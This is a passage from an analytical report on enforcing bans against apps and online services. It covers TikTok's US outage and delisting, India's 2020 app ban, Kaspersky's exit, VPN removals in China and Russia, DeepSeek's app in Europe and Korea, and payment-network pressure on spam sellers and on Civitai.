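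Donati and Fong attribute the price rise to more advertisers bidding for roughly the same number of advertising slots. This does not quite fit the jump in Instagram use, which should have created more slots. Perhaps Meta did not show more advertisements to people who stayed longer, or perhaps the two sets of data cover different groups. The lasting change in spending is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a brief interruption can shift a supplier's income even when its audience returns immediately.

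### India's ban of June 2020

India banned TikTok and 58 other apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border. The government acted under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, citing national sovereignty and security and saying the apps were taking users' data. The Free Press Journal explains that the rules under this section let the government block apps in an emergency before the formal committee review, and that they keep the orders confidential. India was then TikTok's largest foreign market, with about 200 million users.

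On paper, the order covered more enforcement points than PAFACA later did. The China Project's *India bans TikTok, WeChat, and dozens of other Chinese apps* (2020) reported that the ministry told Apple and Google to remove the apps and told telecom operators and internet providers to block them. Shine's *India bans 59 Chinese apps after deadly border clash* reported that people who had TikTok on their phones could still use it the day after the announcement. In a statement quoted by the Lowy Institute, TikTok's Indian branch said it was in the process of complying. Videos stopped streaming in the app within the week.

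*Out in the Open*, by Gosain, Singh and colleagues, found that TikTok's maker was turning Indian users away itself, although internet providers had orders to block the app. The researchers ran the banned apps on phones in India, over four providers that together serve more than 95 percent of the country's internet users, and inspected the traffic. The phone set up a secure connection to TikTok's genuine server, and the notice about the ban came back through that connection. A provider that was blocking the app would have broken the connection or answered in the server's place. The researchers found the same for every other blocked app they examined.

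TikTok at first recognised Indian users by the country code on the phone's SIM card, and later checked their IP address as well. The researchers point out that a maker could build the SIM check into the app, which could then block users without contacting a server. A cooperative maker could in principle disable even standalone software by adding such a check in an update.

The tests cannot rule out that providers blocked some apps in the first days, before the makers took over the blocking. They also don't show why the makers did so. In *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India*, Gosain reports a suggestion that companies hoped the ban would be temporary and wanted to stay on good terms with the government. But they kept blocking after India made the ban permanent in January 2021, in some cases more strictly. Gosain considers the reason unclear. The companies may still have hoped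 to return. The clothing retailer Shein, which had blocked Indian users, is one of the Chinese apps that EMARKETER's *Data Drop* lists as back in Indian stores nearly five years after the ban.

Most makers did much less. India had banned 220 apps by November 2020, and Gosain and colleagues found that 60 of them had apparently ceased to exist anywhere. The other 160 were all missing from the Indian stores, but 136 of them (85 percent) worked normally in India once the researchers installed copies obtained abroad, so for those apps the ban amounted to a delisting.

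That count gives every app equal weight. The 24 whose makers blocked Indian users included TikTok, the game PUBG, the file-sharing program ShareIt and UC Browser, all very widely used, while many of the 136 were minor games and tools. Measured by use, the makers' cooperation had a much larger effect than 24 out of 160 suggests. The June 2020 list also included the document scanner CamScanner, whose basic functions would have kept working after a server shutdown because they need no live connection.

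### Where Indian users went

The research company Kantar compared its panel's online habits before and after the ban. MediaNews4U's *Average Time Spent on Instagram doubled* (2020) published the results on 20 July, three weeks after the order. People had lost some of the most popular apps in the country, but their average time online had fallen by only 6 percent because they spent more time on other apps. Time on Instagram had grown to 2.3 times its earlier level, and time on the Indian platform ShareChat to 2.5 times. Time on Facebook rose by 35 percent and on YouTube by 25 percent.

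American platforms took more of TikTok's Indian audience than the Indian companies that had hoped to inherit it. In the first year, users posted about 6 million short videos a day to Reels, Instagram's imitation of TikTok, against 2.5 million to the Indian app Moj, according to The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). Later estimates put Instagram at 362 million Indian users, YouTube at 462 million, and all Indian video apps combined at 250 million. Some of those people would have used Instagram and YouTube anyway, so the totals are better evidence of which platforms dominated the market than of where TikTok's users went.

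Kantar's comparison has a similar weakness, because India was in the middle of a pandemic and people's habits were changing for many reasons. The economist John List, whom Meta hired as an expert in an antitrust case, dealt with this by estimating what would have happened in India without the ban. He built a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of several countries where TikTok remained available that matched India's pattern of use before June 2020. If Indian use departs from the synthetic control only after the ban, the ban is the likely cause.

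Two weeks into the ban, Indians were spending over 20 percent more time on Facebook, while time in the control had fallen. After nine months, the increase was more than 60 percent for Facebook, against no change in the control. For Instagram it was 150 percent, against about 25 percent. Dividing the two gives the effect on Instagram:

(1 + 1.50) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.50 / 1.25 = 2.0

Indians were spending about twice as much time on Instagram as they would have without the TikTok ban. The effect was still growing after nine months, unlike that of a short outage.

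The exact figure is uncertain. Meta wanted to prove that TikTok was a close competitor, and a large effect helped its case. India banned other social apps on the same day, so the estimate covers all of them together. Meta was also promoting Reels in India during those months, and if it promoted Reels less in the comparison countries, some of the growth came from that promotion. But Kantar found a large and immediate rise by a different method, and YouTube's data from the American outage also point to a rise, so the direction is very likely right.

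The Indian government's stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from collecting Indians' data. This displacement did little to undermine that, because most of the time users had spent on TikTok seems to have gone to American and Indian companies. India had banned dozens of Chinese apps together, so users who left TikTok could not easily move to another large Chinese platform. The American law named only ByteDance's apps at first, so RedNote, another Chinese app, was still available the evening TikTok went offline.

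### How Kaspersky left the United States

The Commerce Department took almost three years to act against Kaspersky. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and Commerce sent the company its initial findings in October 2023. Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American operations and staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected these proposals in its *Final Determination* (2024) because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. The bureau's concern was that software with full access to a computer could serve the Russian government, and it set aside the question of how well the product caught viruses.

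Commerce announced the decision on 20 June 2024. From 20 July, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with American customers. From 29 September, it could no longer update their software or its list of known threats, or operate the Kaspersky Security Network, through which customers' machines send the company data about suspicious files. Commerce also banned resale of the software and its inclusion in other companies' products from that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* explains that the delay was meant to give customers time to find a replacement. Training and purely informational services remained legal.

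Violators faced civil penalties, and criminal ones if they acted wilfully. Since customers could legally keep the program, Commerce relied on the loss of updates and its own warnings to persuade them to switch.

In July, Kaspersky announced that it would leave the American market, and in September its software began installing another antivirus program, UltraAV, and deleting itself. The government had asked for neither step. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* puts the number of machines at nearly 1 million. Many customers were alarmed to find a program they had not chosen. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* says users could not accept or decline the change, although the company had supposedly sent emails about it some weeks earlier.

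Kaspersky's replacement of its own software was probably the most complete removal of installed copies, and it worked only because the company could still change the software on its customers' machines. After 29 September it could not lawfully have sent the update. The replacement also showed why Commerce had been worried, since a company that can swap one program for another overnight could install something malicious in the same way. There is no sign that Kaspersky did so. Customers avoided a gap in protection but had to trust a new supplier with deep access to their computers, and nobody has published a count of how many kept the new program.

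### What Bitsight measured

The security company Bitsight tracks connections between Kaspersky's update servers and internet addresses that it can assign to particular companies and public bodies. *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* (Umbelino and Olcott, 2024) reports that 2,540 American organisations were in contact with those servers in July 2024. The count excludes home users, so it is of little use for studying the machines that received UltraAV.

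Their follow-up, *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, covers April to 30 November 2024. Worldwide, the number of organisations in contact fell 64 percent, from nearly 22,000 to about 8,000, and the number of separate internet addresses fell 71 percent, from over 7 million to 2 million. In the United States, 58 percent of the organisations observed earlier in the year had stopped making contact. The rest included 19 government agencies.

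The order bound only the supplier and never required customers to stop. Umbelino and Olcott describe the remaining American contacts as a sign that the ban had not completely eliminated use by the deadline, but a 58 percent fall in about seven months is substantial for an order of that kind.

Some of the remaining traffic may not have come from real use either. An installed copy can keep contacting the update server after the server stops sending anything, just as TikTok's app could keep looking up an address during the outage, and Bitsight would still record the contact. One forgotten computer may also be enough to keep a large organisation on the list. Umbelino and Olcott acknowledge that some connections come from security research or intelligence work directed at Kaspersky's servers. This is especially plausible for government agencies, some of which have good reason to study the company.

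This explanation probably does not account for all 19 agencies. The earlier study had already found several federal bodies in contact with the servers, seven years after the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove the product. Even when the government orders software deleted from machines it owns, someone still has to find every copy, including those built into other companies' products under another name.

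### Germany's warning and the American ban

Use of Kaspersky products fell faster in some countries that had done less to restrict it. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Organizations Still Using Kaspersky Products Despite Ban* lists Bitsight's figures for four of them.

| Country | Government action | Fall in organisations, April to November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Limits on government use | 70% |
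| Germany | Public warning | 69% |
| Italy | Limits on government use | 65% |
| United States | Ban on sales and updates | 58% |

The dates suggest that Germany's warning was not what led German organisations to drop Kaspersky in 2024, so their decision is not good evidence that a warning works better than a ban. Germany's information security agency issued the warning in March 2022, according to Security Affairs, and the German organisations that Bitsight observed in April 2024 had kept the product for two years despite it. Something else must have changed their minds in 2024, and the American decision is the most obvious candidate. The US Commerce Department had also added Kaspersky's British company to its list of firms subject to export restrictions, which gave businesses outside the United States another reason to worry about the supplier.

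If that is right, the German figure partly reflects the American ban's effect abroad. A multinational company may prefer to use one antivirus product everywhere, and a German buyer may doubt the future of a firm that has lost the American market. Bitsight's data cannot prove this, because they include no comparison country unaffected by the decision. Kaspersky was also losing trust in Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some of the organisations would have left without the American ban.

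The measurement may also understate the American fall. A German organisation that stayed in contact was probably still receiving updates and using a working product. An American one was counted the same way, although it should have received no updates after 29 September. The true gap in working copies could therefore be narrower than 11 percentage points, or even reversed.

The counts also depend on the method. Bitsight reported over 7 million addresses a month in contact with the servers in April, but over 14 million during some weeks before its July study. Addresses move between users, and the two studies may have used different filters. Bitsight also has a commercial interest in finding leftover installations, since it sells a service that tells customers whether they or their vendors still have Kaspersky software. This is no reason to reject the figures, which also include a large decline,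 but no outside group has repeated the count with its own data.

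## App store removals and download counts

TikTok's servers were running again in the United States by the evening of 19 January 2025, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* (Donati and Fong give 14 February). For more than three weeks, delisting was the only part of the ban that still affected users. Governments usually combine delisting with other measures, so its effect is rarely this clear.

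### TikTok outside the stores

Most people who already had TikTok kept using it. EMARKETER's *TikTok’s return to app stores offers a brief reprieve* cites Cloudflare data showing that the app had kept about 90 percent of its American traffic. Apptopia's *TikTok DAU Growth Has Fallen, Churned Users Are Not Going to Competitors* describes drastic drops in daily use in January and February compared with a year earlier. But the number of monthly users was almost flat over 2025, so many people seem to have opened the app less often without giving it up.

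Delisting can explain only part of that decline. The outage happened during the same period, and many people expected a permanent ban. Daily use also stayed below the previous year's level in every month of 2025, long after the app returned to the stores.

Estimates for the first days are especially hard to interpret. Similarweb's *TikTok Sets a Record and the RedNote Craze Subsides* estimates that TikTok had nearly 107 million American users on 19 January, the highest daily figure in a year, although the service was off until after noon. Similarweb suggests that people were opening the app to see whether it worked. The delisting also disrupted its iPhone estimates for the next day.

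New installs did fall, but the loss was small next to the installed base. Americans downloaded TikTok more than 52 million times in 2024, according to Crellin (2025), in *TikTok returns to US app stores weeks after Trump delays ban*. At that rate, 26 days out of the stores would have prevented about 3.7 million downloads:

52,000,000 ÷ 366 × 26 ≈ 3,700,000

That is roughly 2 percent of TikTok's 170 million American users, and many of these people may have waited for the app to return. *TikTok On The Clock, Again* (Greider, 2025) reports that installs rose 82 percent in the six weeks after its return. If that increase is relative to the normal rate, the extra installs equaled about 34 days of normal installs (0.82 × 42), more than the delisting had prevented.

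Android users did not have to wait for TikTok to return to the app store. 9to5Google reported that TikTok put an installation file on its own website, along with one for a smaller version called TikTok Lite. iPhone owners had no equivalent way to install the app.

The ban on redownloads would have mattered more in a longer delisting. In 2025, Apple's customers worldwide averaged 930 million downloads and 2.05 billion redownloads a week, so redownloads were more than two-thirds of the total. If people replace their phones every three years on average, and TikTok never carries over to the new phone, about 2.4 percent of users would lose the app in 26 days and about a third in a year. Some of them would switch to TikTok's website, which had about 10 million American visits a day in 2024 by Similarweb's estimate.

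Without updates, the app would also have deteriorated, as Apple warned in the notice that iClarified reproduced. Nobody seems to have measured a decline, and 26 days was probably too short to cause much of one. A security flaw could have become dangerous within days of its discovery, but compatibility problems would more likely have appeared after a major new version of the phone's software. TikTok controlled its servers and could have kept them working with old copies of the app, so many users might have noticed little for months.

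Removing TikTok from the stores had a much faster effect on income, because it stopped purchases inside the app, where viewers buy virtual coins to give to creators. Ariel (2025), in *TikTok is Back in the US After Enormous Losses*, estimated the lost purchases at $137 million. Of this, ByteDance and the creators would each have received $48 million, and Apple and Google a combined $41 million in fees. The estimate assumes that spending would have kept growing as it had over the previous six months. Greider found in April that purchases in TikTok were still 20 percent below their level before the ban, while YouTube and X had kept their increases from the delisting period. Some paying users, like the larger advertisers, came back more slowly than the audience did.

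### Why stores comply, and with whom

A government that wants an app delisted has to persuade very few companies, and both Apple and Google have a lot to lose by refusing. They removed TikTok even though President Biden had declined to enforce the law on his last day in office and Trump had indicated that he wanted to save the app. Axios' *TikTok goes dark and disappears from app stores* quotes Apple as saying it must follow the law wherever it operates.

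Apple and Google then waited for a letter from Attorney General Bondi, which arrived on the day they restored TikTok. Without the letter, as the analyst Matt Schettenhelm pointed out in a quote to Mobile World Live, they would have been relying on a promise from a president who had already reversed himself on TikTok. The $41 million in lost fees was small compared with the possible penalties. At the maximum penalty of $850 billion, restoring the app early would have made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay it was below about 1 in 20,000. For a penalty of one percent of the maximum, the chance would have had to be below about 1 in 200.

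Fear of penalties can't be the whole explanation, though. *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (Allyn, 2025) reports that Oracle, Amazon Web Services and the network company Akamai faced the same law but resumed their services to TikTok promptly after Trump's first promise. A legal threat of the same size therefore kept the app out of the stores for 26 days but off its servers for only 14 hours. TikTok may have been a more valuable customer to these companies than it was to the stores.

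In Russia, Apple has complied with a government that has much less power over it. When asked in late 2024 about removing apps there, Apple said that disobeying local law could leave it unable to run an app store in the country. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, the US government had encouraged the company to stay.

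But the Russian government does not control Apple's App Store. In June 2026 Apple removed the Russian messenger MAX and then all the apps of VK, the country's largest domestic social media company, despite official protests reported in Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026). VK complained that it was on no sanctions list, which suggests it thought sanctions were the reason. A Kremlin spokesman said tens of millions of people were affected. Countries that rely on American stores to enforce their bans can therefore lose apps they want to keep.

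### Apple's control of installation, and Google's

Delisting is more effective on iPhones because their owners normally can't get apps elsewhere, but the exceptions have grown. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* lists the European Union, Japan and Brazil as places where people can use other app marketplaces. Japan's rules took effect on 18 December 2025, according to MacRumors (2025), and Apple (2026) announced the Brazilian change in June 2026 after an agreement with the competition regulator. People in the EU can also install some apps directly from a developer's website.

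These exceptions are narrow. A user's account must be registered in one of the eligible places, and the user must physically be there. Apple also has to authorise each marketplace and check every app through notarization, which looks for malware and fraud but allows content that Apple's own store would reject. An EU government that wanted to delist an app might now have to approach several marketplaces, or try to persuade Apple to refuse notarization. Apple is technically able to refuse, although it describes notarization as a security check.

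Switching to a foreign store account is a common way to get around a delisting, but a location check makes it much harder. Some people in the United States used to get ByteDance's Chinese apps through a Chinese store account. In early 2026, they found that Apple was refusing downloads and updates because of where their phones were, even if the account was valid, according to a Wired investigation reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026). The change came at about the time the TikTok joint venture took over.

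Android has always let people install apps from outside the official app store, a practice called sideloading. Google is now making this harder for apps whose developers have not proved their identity. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It will start to apply worldwide in January 2027, first to seven app distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps on Google-certified phones. Google says registered apps already account for over 99 percent of Android installs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

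Android phone owners can still install an unregistered app if they are willing to wait. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps: they turn on a setting in the developer menu, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and then return to the menu to allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. Google notes that they can also install one from a computer with a developer tool.

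Google presents the rule as protection against scams. It could also make bans easier to enforce, because Google would hold the identity of almost every developer and a government might press it to cancel a registration. Nothing in the announced rules shows that Google would agree. A company like TikTok, with a verified identity and its own website, could presumably have offered its installation file under the new system too, unless Google cancelled its registration.

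### VPN removals in China and Russia

Removal was more complete in China. AppleCensorship, a project that monitors which apps Apple offers in each country, reports in *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024) that Apple removed all VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 and has kept them out since. It does not say how many apps Apple removed at that time. Its own data list some VPN apps as available in China, but it assumes that these do not work there and has not tested them.

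App removals in Russia began later and rose quickly. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) compares Apple's annual figures.

| Year | Apps Apple removed in Russia at the authorities' demand |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 171 |
| 2025 | 1,213 |

The 2025 total was more than half of all the apps Apple removed for governments that year. China accounted for only 196, but Apple counts just the apps it removes during a year, not those it removed earlier or never admitted. China cleared out its VPNs in 2017, so it had few left to remove, and its low count doesn't show that its store is freer.

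Apple also doesn't disclose which apps it removed. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most of the 2025 removals were VPNs. Meduza sees some support for this in Google's count of 801 Russian demands that year to remove tools for getting around blocks.

In July 2024, Russian media reported that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, had ordered Apple to remove 25 VPN apps. AppleCensorship ran repeated independent tests of the store and found that more than 50 disappeared over the summer, several on the same days. It suggested that either Roskomnadzor had understated its demands or Apple was removing some apps without being asked. Apple later reported 171 removals on demand, which favours the first explanation, although that total includes other kinds of app, such as Radio Liberty's.

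By 16 September 2024, 98 of the 348 VPN apps that AppleCensorship had identified were missing from the Russian App Store. Novaya Gazeta Europe overstates Apple's removals that year by counting all 98. At least 31 were already missing before March 2024, and some of their developers may have withdrawn them or never offered them in Russia. The other 250 apps, or 72 percent, were still available. Many well-known services were missing, including NordVPN, Proton VPN and ExpressVPN, but an iPhone owner in Russia could still find a VPN without much trouble.

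In 2026 Roskomnadzor extended its demands to apps that contain no VPN service. These apps, called clients, connect to a server that the user has to rent or set up separately. Apple removed several in March, and on 28 April it told the developer AdGuard that its client TrustTunnel was illegal in Russia. TechRadar's *Apple removes AdGuard’s TrustTunnel from Russian App Store amid censorship push* (2026) adds that Google had mostly resisted similar requests. Happ, a popular client, disappeared from Apple's store in June and came back a few days later. Apple removed Incy, one of the apps people used in its place, on 27 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026).

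Removing a VPN client from the App Store makes the VPN harder to set up for people with little technical knowledge, although the server is unaffected. The number of such people matters more to a censor than the number of experts. But as long as Apple keeps admitting new clients, Roskomnadzor has to find and report each one.

### Why downloads are not users

Russian users downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier (Meduza, *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March*). Downloads from March 2025 to March 2026 came to 35.7 million, 21.27 million of them in the first three months of 2026.

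The 35.7 million figure counts VPN downloads in Russia rather than new users, and one person can account for several downloads. If someone installs a VPN that stops connecting after a week, then tries three more and keeps the last, Google Play records four downloads for one user. The count also excludes people who have used the same VPN since 2024, people with iPhones and people who sideloaded their VPN.

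Where both numbers are known, there were far fewer active users than downloads. Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google Play about 14.4 million times between March and December 2025, if we subtract the first quarter of 2026 from the total. At the end of 2025, the five most popular apps had 7.3 million active users combined. The comparison is rough because the user figure covers only those five apps and may count people twice if they use more than one.

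Successful blocking can even increase downloads, because people whose VPN has just failed look for another. TechRadar's *Russia’s battle against VPNs is entering a new phase* (2026) reports that most VPN protocols, the methods these apps use to connect, no longer worked in Russia. The provider Windscribe lost almost 90 percent of its Russian traffic in a new wave of blocks confirmed on 20 January 2026, in the same quarter that downloads surged.

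Repeated attempts alone probably don't explain a fourteenfold increase in downloads, since each person would have had to try 14 times as many apps as before. Russia was also blocking WhatsApp and Telegram, which gave millions of people a new reason to want a VPN. The number of users almost certainly rose, but by much less than the number of downloads. Surveys are a better way to estimate the number of users.

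RedNote kept some of its new users even after its downloads fell sharply. In the five days after TikTok returned to the American app stores, RedNote's downloads fell 91 percent, according to The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025). Its daily users were still about a quarter above their level before TikTok's delisting.

### The DeepSeek app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

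The Chinese company DeepSeek released the AI model R1 in January 2025, both as a chatbot app that runs on the company's servers and as weights anyone could download. Data protection authorities in several countries soon took an interest in the app because it sent users' personal data to China.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy the next day. The authority found the company's answers inadequate and ordered it on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data.

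DeepSeek reached an agreement with South Korea's privacy commission and suspended new downloads there on 15 February while it worked on complying with Korean law. It resumed them in late April. As with TikTok, people who already had the app could keep using it, although the commission advised them to be careful with personal information. The chatbot's website also stayed open.

Berlin's data protection commissioner first asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German stores or make its data transfers lawful. When the company did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store that receives such a report must examine it and decide for itself. The Act treats binding orders from national authorities separately, and these are rare. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* lists 13 orders to act against illegal content from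 all the member states, as of 1 July 2025.

None of these measures applied to the weights, which stayed available for download throughout. This was consistent with what the regulators wanted, since someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data. Removing the app would have done almost nothing for a government worried about what the model could do or might help people do.

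## Payment records and card-network pressure

Delisting cut TikTok's income by stopping purchases inside the app. Banks and card companies can also stop purchases from sellers that don't use an app store. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from websites selling counterfeit software and unlicensed drugs, where researchers made purchases to study them. In 2025, Civitai, a site where people share AI models that generate images, came under similar pressure.

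### How a card payment reaches the seller

Suppose a customer pays $50 for a program on a website. The site sends the card number and the price to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank sends a request through Visa's or Mastercard's network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank checks the account and the seller's type of business, and if it approves, it reserves the $50. The money usually moves about a day later.

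The acquiring bank takes on much of the risk, because customers can dispute a charge months afterwards and the bank has to cover the refund if the seller has vanished. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain that a risky seller may therefore pay 10 percent or more of each sale in fees, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent. The bank also commonly holds back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. For a shop with sales of $500,000 a month and the longest holding period, the bank would be keeping about:

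$500,000 × 10% × 6 = $300,000

A shop can lose its card sales if the acquiring bank, which handles its card payments, closes its account over a crime. The card network can fine or expel the bank, so the bank has little reason to defend a customer who attracts complaints. This makes the bank an enforcement point even when the shop is in a country whose police will not help.

### Why a few banks matter more than thousands of websites

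In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam emails between August and October 2010. Many led to shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or software. The researchers traced these shops to 69,002 web domains but only 45 sales programs and brands.

They then tried to buy from the major programs with prepaid Visa cards. Of 120 attempts, 76 were authorised, and the card issuer supplied records identifying the seller's bank for each. Thirteen banks handled all 76 payments, and three of them served the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam.

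Levchenko and colleagues had no sales figures. They weighted each program by how much spam advertised it, so the 95 percent is a share of spam, though people sometimes repeat it as a share of sales. A heavily advertised shop may sell little, but the concentration is still striking.

Spammers could replace domains more easily than banks. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company accounting for almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains, but a new domain could be bought for under a dollar. A new account with an acquiring bank took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no middleman offering one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw many programs change banks, but only one new bank appeared beyond the original 13.

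### What happened when brand owners complained

The 2011 study identified a promising enforcement point but did not test it. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, were able to test it when brand owners began complaining to the card networks. A brand owner made a test purchase, the network identified the acquiring bank, and the bank had to deal with the seller or risk a fine. Visa had also tightened its rules on drug and counterfeit sales in June 2011.

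The researchers followed 25 drug programs and 15 counterfeit-software programs for about two years. They made 676 attempts to buy, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared from their purchase records within 30 days.

A business can keep operating after one of its accounts is closed. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

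| Sellers and accounts | Same bank | New bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints pushed drug sellers to new banks, but these figures show no sign that complaints put more of those sellers out of business. Among software sellers, the share with no further successful purchase doubled, although that group contains only 16 accounts. Brand owners chose which accounts to complain about, so those accounts may have differed from the rest from the start.

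Better evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the counterfeit-software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign succeeded because one large software company went after every program and then each new account the program opened. The complaints against drug sellers were less thorough, and those sellers had more money and experience.

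The surviving sellers adapted in ways that lost them customers. Some drug programs demanded a photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, and an advertiser for one of them complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Others had their payments recorded under a false type of business, such as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 about 10 percent of the drug purchases were recorded under the wrong type of business, but by the last two months of the study the share was close to 70 percent.

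Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their banks by dropping only the complaining company's products. They continued to sell other companies' software illegally, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and no other owner did.

Few sellers managed without card payments. Some tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, but these did not save the software programs. That was in 2012, and more people can pay in cryptocurrency now. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, tested payment pressure on services that knock websites offline for a fee and found that it could limit what these services did and make it riskier for them to accept payments.

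### Free apps and paid VPNs

All of these sellers depended on customers paying them directly. Most people who use TikTok pay nothing, so they could keep watching when the delisting stopped purchases. Its advertising revenue comes from companies, so a government that wanted to cut it off would have to act against the advertisers or the app's bank accounts. Even then, a large owner can run an app at a loss for a long time. The payment terms of the 2020 WeChat order would likewise have stopped money transfers but not messaging.

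A paid VPN is more exposed because it has to rent servers and usually charges each user a subscription. Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and cards from Russian banks stopped working with foreign sellers. Foreign VPN companies therefore lost the simplest way to charge Russian customers, although nobody had aimed the suspension at them. The suspension worked against Western governments' interest in helping Russians reach blocked news sites.

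Russian VPN downloads surged in early 2026, which shows that demand continued after the card networks left. Free VPNs need no card, and a seller inside Russia can accept domestic cards, though it then relies on a bank that the Russian government can pressure. We can't infer much from the surge about how many paying customers the foreign companies lost or how the rest paid, because it came four years after the networks left and the downloads include free apps.

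### Civitai and the models of real people

Most of the models on Civitai are adapters, small files that change what a larger image model produces. Someone can train an adapter on photographs of one person, and anyone who downloads it can generate pictures of that person. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025. Of these, 33,804 (about 15 percent) were labeled as models of real people.

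Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users got around this by downloading an adapter that reproduced a woman's likeness, combining it with a pornographic adapter, and making the images on their own or rented computers. The victims included film stars, minor internet personalities and private individuals. Civitai could not monitor this use, but it controlled the downloads.

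Civitai also needed money, which it raised by selling memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz that users spend to generate images. Under pressure from payment firms, it announced new rules in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the rules banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people, and made such depictions harder to find.

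Despite the concessions, Civitai told users on 20 May that its card processor would stop serving it on the 23rd, and the processor left a day early. Users could no longer use cards to buy Buzz or to start or renew memberships. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the company had months of funds left and planned to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers. Civitai still kept the April rules, because specialist payment firms had required them before they would discuss taking it on.

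On 22 May Civitai went further and banned every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says those talks could continue only if it made this change that week. The announcement also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a newly signed American law against nonconsensual intimate images. New laws probably made the payment firms more nervous, but they don't explain the deadline or the breadth of the ban. Civitai also removed innocent pictures, including fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face.

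Other sites also came under pressure. In July, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, announced what it called temporary restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms also pressed the games site Itch.io over its content. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a warning that this would damage art and communication more widely. Payment firms can act quickly because they don't have to show that something is illegal before refusing to handle it, but this also gives a site's users little chance to object.

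Civitai regained card payments for at least part of its business by splitting it to satisfy the payment firms. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site that accepted cards and allowed only material suitable for work, while the main site continued to offer adult content (Civitai, 2025). The software sellers had made a smaller change for the same reason when they dropped one brand.

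### What came back on Hugging Face

Some users began saving models as soon as Civitai mentioned trouble with payment firms, and by late May their Discord group had more than 100 members. Civitai then blocked access to many models sooner than they had expected, and one member said that many thousands of models could not be backed up. Maiberg also found a maker of nonconsensual images complaining that the removals had affected him, so the ban caused at least some disruption.

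In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, the public repository. The reporter found them using a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. Many had meaningless names, so a search for a celebrity would not find them, but the group of users had built a separate website that matched the old listings to the new copies. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions.

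Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media, well above the January count of 33,804. People may have uploaded more after January, or the two counts may differ in how they include unlabelled models and multiple versions. If the larger figure is right, about one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The true survival rate must be higher, because people had also kept private copies and used other sites. The volunteers may have saved the most popular models first, in which case the tenth on Hugging Face would account for much more than a tenth of the use.

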